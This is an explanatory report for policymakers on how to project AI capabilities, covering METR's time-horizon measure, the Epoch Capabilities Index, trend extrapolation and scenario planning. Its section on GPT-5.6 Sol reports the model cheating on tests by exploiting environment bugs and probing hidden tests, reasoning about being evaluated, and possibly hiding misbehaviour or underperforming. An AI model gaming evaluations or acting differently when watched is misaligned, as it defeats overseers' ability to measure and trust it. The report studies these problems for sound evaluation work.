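# Projecting technological trajectories for policymakers: evaluations, trends, models and scenarios under uncertainty

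## What a technology projection is and how one is built

A technology projection describes how a technology would develop if a set of stated assumptions held. Governments use projections when they must commit money or pass laws before anyone knows how far a technology will advance. Climate scientists and defence planners have used them for decades, and their most disputed use today is for artificial intelligence (AI).

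A government settling its budget this winter must decide whether to pay now to harden hospital and power networks against AI-run cyberattacks, or wait and spend the money elsewhere. By 2028, AI systems may be able to carry out software projects that take a skilled programmer a month, and some of those projects could be cyberattacks. Officials are likely to see two kinds of evidence early, which are test results and expert estimates of when a capability will arrive. The test results come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems and updated its measurements in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), who relays reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The expert estimate comes from RAND (2025), a US policy research organisation writing with the Centre for Future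 Generations. It gave 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as a plausible window for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

Neither the test result nor the date is enough to set the budget. The test result describes current systems on tasks that METR chose, and results differ on other tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents succeeded at only 35% of real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The date is for AGI, which is a different and broader achievement. A system might complete month-long software projects while still failing at much other office work, so the danger to hospitals could come well before AGI. Officials also need to know how long the defences take to build and how much they would help if the capability arrived early,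 arrived late or fell into the wrong hands.

### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a way a quantity could evolve in the future. Unlike a prediction, a projection is conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. According to the World Bank's glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". AI researchers usually speak of a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, given with a probability or a range, that people can later score against the outcome.

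*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of a projection and of a forecast. In January 2026 the best system on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human engineer that long. The time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. The projection, which assumes that pace continues, is somewhat less than 20 hours for the leading system by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had quickened, so forecast 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to about 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports, roughly 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's range, but the comparison is loose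 because METR had added much longer tasks by then.

Unlike a forecaster, an analyst whose projection turns out wrong can always say that the assumptions failed. This defense is fair only if the analyst wrote the assumptions down beforehand in a form that others can check.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans whether or not they think it likely. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, includes a scenario in which AI progress slows but adoption is still significant and security measures struggle to contain many harms. The paper does not estimate how likely this scenario is. The scenario is useful for challenging a minister's assumption that slow progress would mean little danger.

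Scenarios matter most where probabilities are hard to estimate. Under ordinary risk, the outcome is uncertain but the odds are reasonably well known. A health service with decades of records cannot predict which winter will bring severe influenza, but it can estimate how often one comes and keep beds ready. Under deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This is the case in AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, observes that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and from the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Researchers have developed methods for such cases, and *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* traces their use in climate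 assessment.

Tests will probably show within a few years whether AI systems can do month-long projects. The Government Office for Science's claim that more data can reduce risk but not uncertainty is therefore partly too strong for the budget question. But officials must allocate the money before those results are available, and no test can settle how they should weigh a small chance of disaster against a certain cost.

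### Doubling times and probabilities

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity stands at *H* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it stands at *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*), and it reaches a target *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

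The formula's result for the budget question depends heavily on its inputs. A month of work is about 160 hours and a week about 40, so systems that now manage a week need two more doublings to manage a month. With Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months, they would get there around the middle of 2027. With the seven months that Sarma and colleagues report for 2019 to 2025, they would get there in January 2028. The dates are later if the starting point comes from real work instead of test tasks. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of real work tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, which suggests a starting point near three hours and leaves almost six doublings to go. The same two doubling times then give the middle of 2028 and early 2030. Even these later dates assume that performance on real work grows as fast as performance on tests, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues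 from the companies' internal data that it grows far more slowly.

A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible outcome, and the chances add up to one. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that systems first manage month-long projects in 2027, 25% for 2028, 14% for 2029 and 11% for 2030, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, the most probable year, is 2028. The median, the point with half the probability on each side, falls in 2030. A newspaper could honestly report either as the expected date. Officials who must have defences ready by the end of 2028 need to know the probability that the capability arrives by then, which is 35%.

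Forecasters use percentiles to give other points in their range. Cotra's 15 hours was a 20th percentile, so she saw about one chance in five of a lower result, and her 40 hours was an 80th percentile. The lower figure is 9 hours from 24 and the upper figure is 16 hours from it, but each differs from 24 by a factor of about 1.6. Forecasters who expect exponential growth tend to think in multiples, so their ranges look lopsided when measured in hours.

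### The working parts

A full projection for policy has seven parts. Few published projections contain all seven, and a reader can often learn more from which part is missing than from the final figure.

| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure present capability | AI systems, and tasks of known difficulty | A score for each system, with a margin of error |
| Extend the trend | Scores with their dates | A curve that holds if the past pace continues |
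| Model the causes | The curve, and data on computing power, research labour and money | Paths that shift when an input shifts |
| Simulate what people do | Those paths, and the aims and powers of firms, states and attackers | Possible reactions, some of which alter the paths |
| Merge the evidence | Curves, model results and expert forecasts | One probability distribution, or several where the sources conflict |
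| Build scenarios | The merged range, and the important factors still unresolved | A few coherent and contrasting futures |
| Test policies | The scenarios, and the policies under consideration | How each policy fares in each future |

Even the first step requires judgement. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sampling error can be just as serious. The 12-hour estimate that upset Cotra's forecast had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or one to two years of progress at the rates above. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) state in the title of their November update that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are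 getting harder to measure".

Extending the trend carries that margin of error forward and assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it. Analysts can use causal models to examine this assumption. Recent findings about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show why such models are needed. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research itself. Analysts can include this feedback loop in a causal model and study what would strengthen or weaken it, which they cannot do with a curve fitted to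 scores from before October 2025. The evidence comes from a single company, though, and Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes the published study as heavily redacted, which limits what outsiders can check.

People also respond to what they expect. RAND has studied this with exercises in which participants advise the US government during an imagined AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first argued for a more aggressive response than others did to the same imagined technology, one that would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. A later series by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also titled *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about an AI-generated virus with 119 officials, analysts and specialists.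 Such exercises reveal options and disagreements that a trend curve leaves out, but they do not show how often real officials would choose each option.

Merging forecasts from different methods can create false confidence if the methods share the same errors. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they treat the agreement of independent methods as a stronger signal. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers can all see the same benchmark charts and company announcements. An error in one widely watched measurement could therefore shift all their forecasts together.

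The last two parts use the evidence to advise officials. Officials compare funding the defences now, funding them in stages and waiting, and consider how each choice would turn out if the technology advanced slowly or quickly. If they wait, they can set a trigger in advance, meaning an observable result that reopens the decision, such as an AI system completing a multiweek software project alone.

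The order can change, and climate researchers put scenarios near the start. They describe how society and the economy might develop, use economic and energy models to derive emissions from each description, and feed the emissions into climate models, which produce the projection. Climate researchers and the UK government's scenario writers both leave certain policies out of the baseline so that users can add a policy and compare the result with the baseline.

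### Capability, deployment and social change

Many disagreements about when a technology will arrive occur because people are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment occurs when widely used products or work routines include the capability. Societal transformation begins when it has significant, measurable effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

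Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and point out that both may be correct. Suppose a company's system meets the researcher's standard for AGI in 2030, and the company spends two years working on cost and safety before selling it. Customers then have to reorganise their work, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and national statistics show a clear change only in 2045. The delay was longer for electricity, where productivity gains across US manufacturing lagged first adoption by two to four decades.

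Software can spread much faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable systems might even help install themselves. The user count shows that deployment can be quick, but it is weaker evidence about the third stage, because the delay in the factories came after the first firms had adopted electricity. An analyst can find out whether the researcher and the economist really disagree by asking each the other's question. Sometimes they do. According to Sarma and colleagues, substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same.

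Which stage to watch depends on the policy. Retraining programmes can follow the labour market, which gives more time to observe and adjust. Network defences cannot wait that long, because a dangerous capability can do harm before most firms have adopted it. Even a public release may be a late warning. The Indian Express describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that staff were using although the company had not released them. An outside attacker would still need access through a release, a leak or a theft, so a capability can exist before hospitals face it, and the budget needs an estimate of both dates.

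### Who produces projections for governments

Governments do some of this work themselves. The Government Office for Science prepared its scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and its science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI systems. Much of the rest comes from outside government. METR and the research group Epoch AI provide measurements and trends, the platform Metaculus provides crowd forecasts, and RAND provides reviews and exercises. AI companies publish figures about their own research, which nobody else can collect.

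Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but that independence is incomplete. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The RAND review discloses its own unusual tie to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose language models drafted most of its prose. The human authors directed the work and checked the drafts, finding errors that included citations to papers that did not exist.

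## Turning capability evaluations into a scale that can be projected

To project AI progress, an analyst needs a quantity to plot against time. Benchmark scores, which give the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes, extrapolate badly. They are good enough for ranking models of the same year, and companies publish them with almost every new model.

Benchmark scores are hard to project because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best system scores 10% on a benchmark in one year, 50% in the next and 90% in the third. A straight line through these points gives an impossible 130% for the fourth year. An S-shaped curve gives 99%, which is possible but of little use to an official, because the benchmark has no tasks hard enough to show what else the new system can do. David Rein, a researcher at METR, described the usual pattern in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on risks from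 AI. Developers improve their models until the benchmark saturates, which means that scores reach 100% or stop just short of it because some tasks contain errors. Evaluators then write a harder benchmark, and scores start again near zero. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast scores for the systems of 2035, because nobody has yet built benchmarks that would challenge them.

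Percentage points also have no fixed size. A rise from 50% to 60% may reflect a large gain in ability on one benchmark and a small gain on another, depending on how difficulty varies across the tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same increase, and argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If Lewis is right, claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down are hard to justify, because they compare the sizes of different improvements. A projection can still be made without fixed units if past systems follow a regular pattern on the scale and some point on it corresponds to a result that officials care about, such as completing a month-long software project.

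METR and Epoch AI each offer a replacement for the raw score. METR rates tasks by how long people take to complete them, and Epoch uses statistics to place many benchmarks on a single scale.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West. METR usually reports the time horizon, measured in human working time, at a 50% success rate, but also calculates it at 80%.

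Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. One of the easiest is to choose which of a few files is most likely to hold a password, based on their names. A task of medium difficulty is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the hardest, the model has to repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent words. Machine learning engineers need about eight hours to do this decently. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 when it replaced the original suite.

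METR then times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that measuring tasks by how long they take people hides a kind of difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer olympiad questions that very few people can answer, yet they fail at long chores, so METR wants a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires.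 The choice is reasonable, but officials considering cyberattacks should remember that a one-hour task only a few specialists can do may be more dangerous than a routine task that takes a week.

Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

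Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. If *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted *h* and *β* are the values that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so twenty variations on one exercise weigh less than twenty different exercises.

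The same formula gives horizons for other success rates. Rearranging it gives the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to *h* = 720 minutes and *β* = 0.6. This is the Anthropic model whose 12-hour estimate convinced Cotra that her forecast was too conservative. With these values, the 80% horizon is 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. The odds of success on a two-hour task are 6^0.6, or about 2.9 to one, which is a success rate of about 75%. So a model that a newspaper could describe as able to do 12 hours of work would fail about one in four two-hour tasks. On a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, its success rate is about 33%.

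Some work requires 98% reliability or better before anyone would automate it. The formula gives a 98% horizon of about one minute for the same model, but METR does not trust the curve at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in every length band, almost none of them faulty.

### How much the analysis moves the result

METR computes its error bars with a bootstrap. It draws a new suite at random from the old one, choosing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This range shows how much the horizon might differ if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. It often reaches a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

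These error bars do not include uncertainty about the human times or the shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR published an analysis of those choices, which began by describing an error METR had made. Its fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes (a common technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the suite, so most of their data lie above the 50% mark, and a flatter curve reaches that mark at a longer task length. METR removed the penalty that month.

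The logistic curve causes a similar distortion even without any mistake. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the program can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. This effect may partly explain why the two horizons in the worked example differ by a factor of ten, while the original paper found a factor of about five.

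METR tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. It compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

A high score may also reflect memory if the model saw the test's tasks or answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR dropped them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models moved by less than 10%. Almost all of the fall came from four long research-engineering tasks. On each of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and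 simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of task. Even if so, the drop is a warning that four tasks can move the leading result by almost five hours.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks at the top of the range are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones.

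| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Drop the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Somewhat lower for many recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the leading models, possibly 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0 to 50% |

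METR points out that most reasonable choices keep the estimate inside the published error bars, which for Opus 4.6 run from 5.3 to 66 hours. But nearly all of them lower the 50% horizon, so a projection that starts at 12 hours is more likely to start too high than too low. Starting at 5 hours 20 minutes instead would delay every later date by a little more than one doubling, or four to eight months at the doubling times given earlier.

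METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this. Opus 4.6 passes nearly all the short tasks, so they provide almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. The time horizon therefore has a ceiling, even though it was meant to avoid the ceiling of ordinary benchmarks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

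### GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer tests

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests. METR obtained three horizons from the same set of runs.

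| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings. Each treatment has a serious fault. The standard rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with software projects it never did.

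METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is sensible for judging one model's risk. When projecting capabilities, however, if an evaluator uses the trend to interpret an unclear measurement, that measurement cannot be independent evidence that the trend has continued.

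The standard rule can also mislead officials who are worried about hospital networks. A model that finds a flaw in a test environment and uses it to extract hidden files has failed at software engineering, but what it did resembles the skill these officials fear. They would want such attempts counted separately.

METR has since widened its tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. According to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review, one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.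 In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks raises the longest time horizon that can be measured, but tasks that depend on judgement don't fit easily into the formula, which requires a clear pass or fail. Experts may disagree, for example, about whether a proposed evaluation is any good.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by using models' existing scores on many benchmarks. Epoch combines the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who took different tests. Each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch fits all these values together to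 bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. For example, with *a* = 1, an old model that scores 50% on an easy benchmark has an ability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, so its ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is four units above the old model's ability. Epoch can therefore stop using a saturated benchmark without breaking the series, as long as some models have taken both the old tests and the new.

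The formula has the same shape as METR's, with *C* in place of log *h* and *D* in place of log *t*. METR measures how hard a task is by timing people, while Epoch infers it from which models fail. That makes the ECI easier to extend, but its units have no meaning outside the index, so an official cannot locate a month-long project on the scale. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch has to set the zero point by convention. It has to set the size of a unit by convention too.

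Analysts get round this by converting ECI points into hours. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 15 points would multiply the horizon by eight. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so applying it to stronger ones assumes that the same relation holds where time-horizon estimates become unreliable.

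A single index also hides differences between kinds of ability. If one model is better at mathematics and another at operating a computer screen, their ranking depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Epoch has checked the index against its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

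### What the tests leave out

Test tasks are tidier than most work. Those in METR's suite are self-contained, have clear instructions, and require no knowledge of a company's code or history. Even within the original suite, models did much worse on the tasks that METR rated as messier.

The success of OpenAI's agents on internal work depends heavily on the type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam finds a large gap between such internal data and the benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, models manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's own upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons converted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

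Part of this gap may come from differences in whose time is used to measure the tasks. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies use their own experts' times, this difference could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four for messiness and everything else. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

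Horizons differ even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a website on screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at similar rates. The measure did not work well for video. Models could answer most questions about hour-long videos, but METR doubted that a video's length is a good guide to how hard a question about it is.

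A model will also often do better with more computing at test time, which lets it reason for longer or try again, so an evaluator who sets a small computing budget measures a weaker system than a well-funded user would have. The model from the worked example has a 33% chance of completing a week-long task. With eight independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, the chance that at least one works is about 96%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again. Attackers are still well placed to benefit from repeated attempts, since it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked.

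Budgets vary widely in practice. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If a capability evaluation doesn't state its budget, readers can't tell which of these levels of spending its results apply to. A curve of success against spending would be the most useful result for a projection.

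Evaluators also have to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. They write instructions, supply tools and choose a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. METR found no significant difference between its scaffold and Claude Code or Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, although critics had suspected that its scaffold held models back. Elicitation also takes time, and METR had only ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for its capability tests. Attackers with a released model could spend months finding better ways to use it.

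Keeping tasks secret does not fully solve contamination. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's suite needs the same kind of task. METR acknowledges that any such task could also be used for training. A model could therefore score well on tasks it has never seen because it has practised thousands like them, and still do poorly at work that cannot be marked automatically. To avoid overstating performance in real work, METR would have to write tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on, which it describes as hard.

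Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do worse, which would make its score understate its ability. Evaluators can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI allowed METR to do. METR warns that if future models show less misbehaviour, this could be because they have learned to avoid detection.

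### What METR claims for the measure

METR's chart is widely seen outside specialist circles. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople constantly sharing it, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors published METR's reply to such interpretations and to critics of the method.

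A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and models usually finish them much faster. An employer may still be unable to hand over every task shorter than that. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate, because someone still has to write the instructions, check the output and fix the failures. A model that fails less often may also fail in ways that take longer to fix. Small differences between models' horizons mean little because the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

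The author stands by the long-run rate of growth. The tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times have little effect on a trend over many years. If METR had overestimated every horizon by half, the growth rate would be unchanged. This reasoning fails if the error grows with task length. The human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured, and Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

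*How to game the METR plot* makes a more basic objection, that steady exponential growth follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. A new model that solves one more long task will land near the trend line, and METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. The objection is partly right, because the results for Opus 4.6 show how much a few long tasks can matter. But METR fits each model separately, and the curve does not determine when companies release better models, so the horizons would have stayed flat if progress had stopped for two years.

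The measure is less informative for tasks of the length that matters most for long-range policy. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but the suite that METR described in its reply had no tasks in which a model interacts with a person over several exchanges. A three-year horizon could mean that a model completes a three-year project either with regular feedback from a manager or with none. METR's author accepts that there is no right answer, and that reasonable choices of task could produce quite different trends.

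## Extending the trend

The simplest way to project a capability is to assume that it will keep growing as fast as it has so far. An analyst takes a measurement for each leading AI system, such as METR's time horizon, and fits a straight line to its logarithm against the system's release date:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt*

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the release date in years, and *b* is the number of doublings a year. Linear regression finds the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. The doubling time is 1/*b* years, so at 2.79 doublings a year it is 131 days.

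Regression uses every point, so it can give a different doubling time from one calculated using only the first and last models. In the table that METR published in January 2026, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. METR's fitted line for the same period gives a doubling time of 131 days, partly because most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, when growth was faster.

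### From 12 hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), so a system that could do month-long tasks would need a horizon 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR's January table gives three doubling times, each based on data going back to a different date.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to a month | Date, from 12 hours | Date, from 5 hours 20 minutes |
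|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 500 days | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 340 days | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The last column starts from METR's noise-corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 on the private tasks. Changing the start year moves the date by over a year, more than the lower starting horizon does.

An honest line also needs a range. If *n* models lie around the line with a typical scatter *s*, the variance of a prediction for date *t* is

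*s*²[1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²]

where *t̄* is the average release date. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, because a small error in the slope matters more the further the analyst extends the line. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Starting from 12 hours, this puts month-long tasks between March and October 2027, a spread of seven months. It puts year-long tasks between April 2028 and May 2029, a spread of 13 months. Neither range allows for error in the starting horizon or for a change in the rate of growth.

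### Which models to include

A long record averages out the errors in individual measurements, but it may include years when progress had different causes. A short record responds faster to change but rests on few models. METR's estimate since 2024 has no confidence interval in the January table. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about that table, notes that the estimate rested on only six data points when METR first suggested a speed-up in 2024.

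The estimates have changed as new models arrived and METR changed its tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's new task suite gave 89 days for the whole period since 2024, compared with 109 on the old suite. For the period since 2023, the new suite gave 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. The new tasks had lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

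*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports METR's doubling times, fitted to models up to April 2026, as about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. The January figures for these longer records were similar, so neither METR's March correction to its fitting method nor the newest models changed the long-run rates much.

Choosing the start date after looking at the chart can also exaggerate growth. An analyst who starts the line where the points begin to climb will find faster growth even if the climb was partly luck. The choice is easier to defend if something else happened at that date, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length in late 2024. The comparison period can also affect the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the acceleration METR found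 at Anthropic may be a return to normal.

The slope is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time while allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. It would leave the doubling time unchanged but shift the projected date for month-long tasks by 1.2 doublings, or between 107 and 236 days at METR's three rates.

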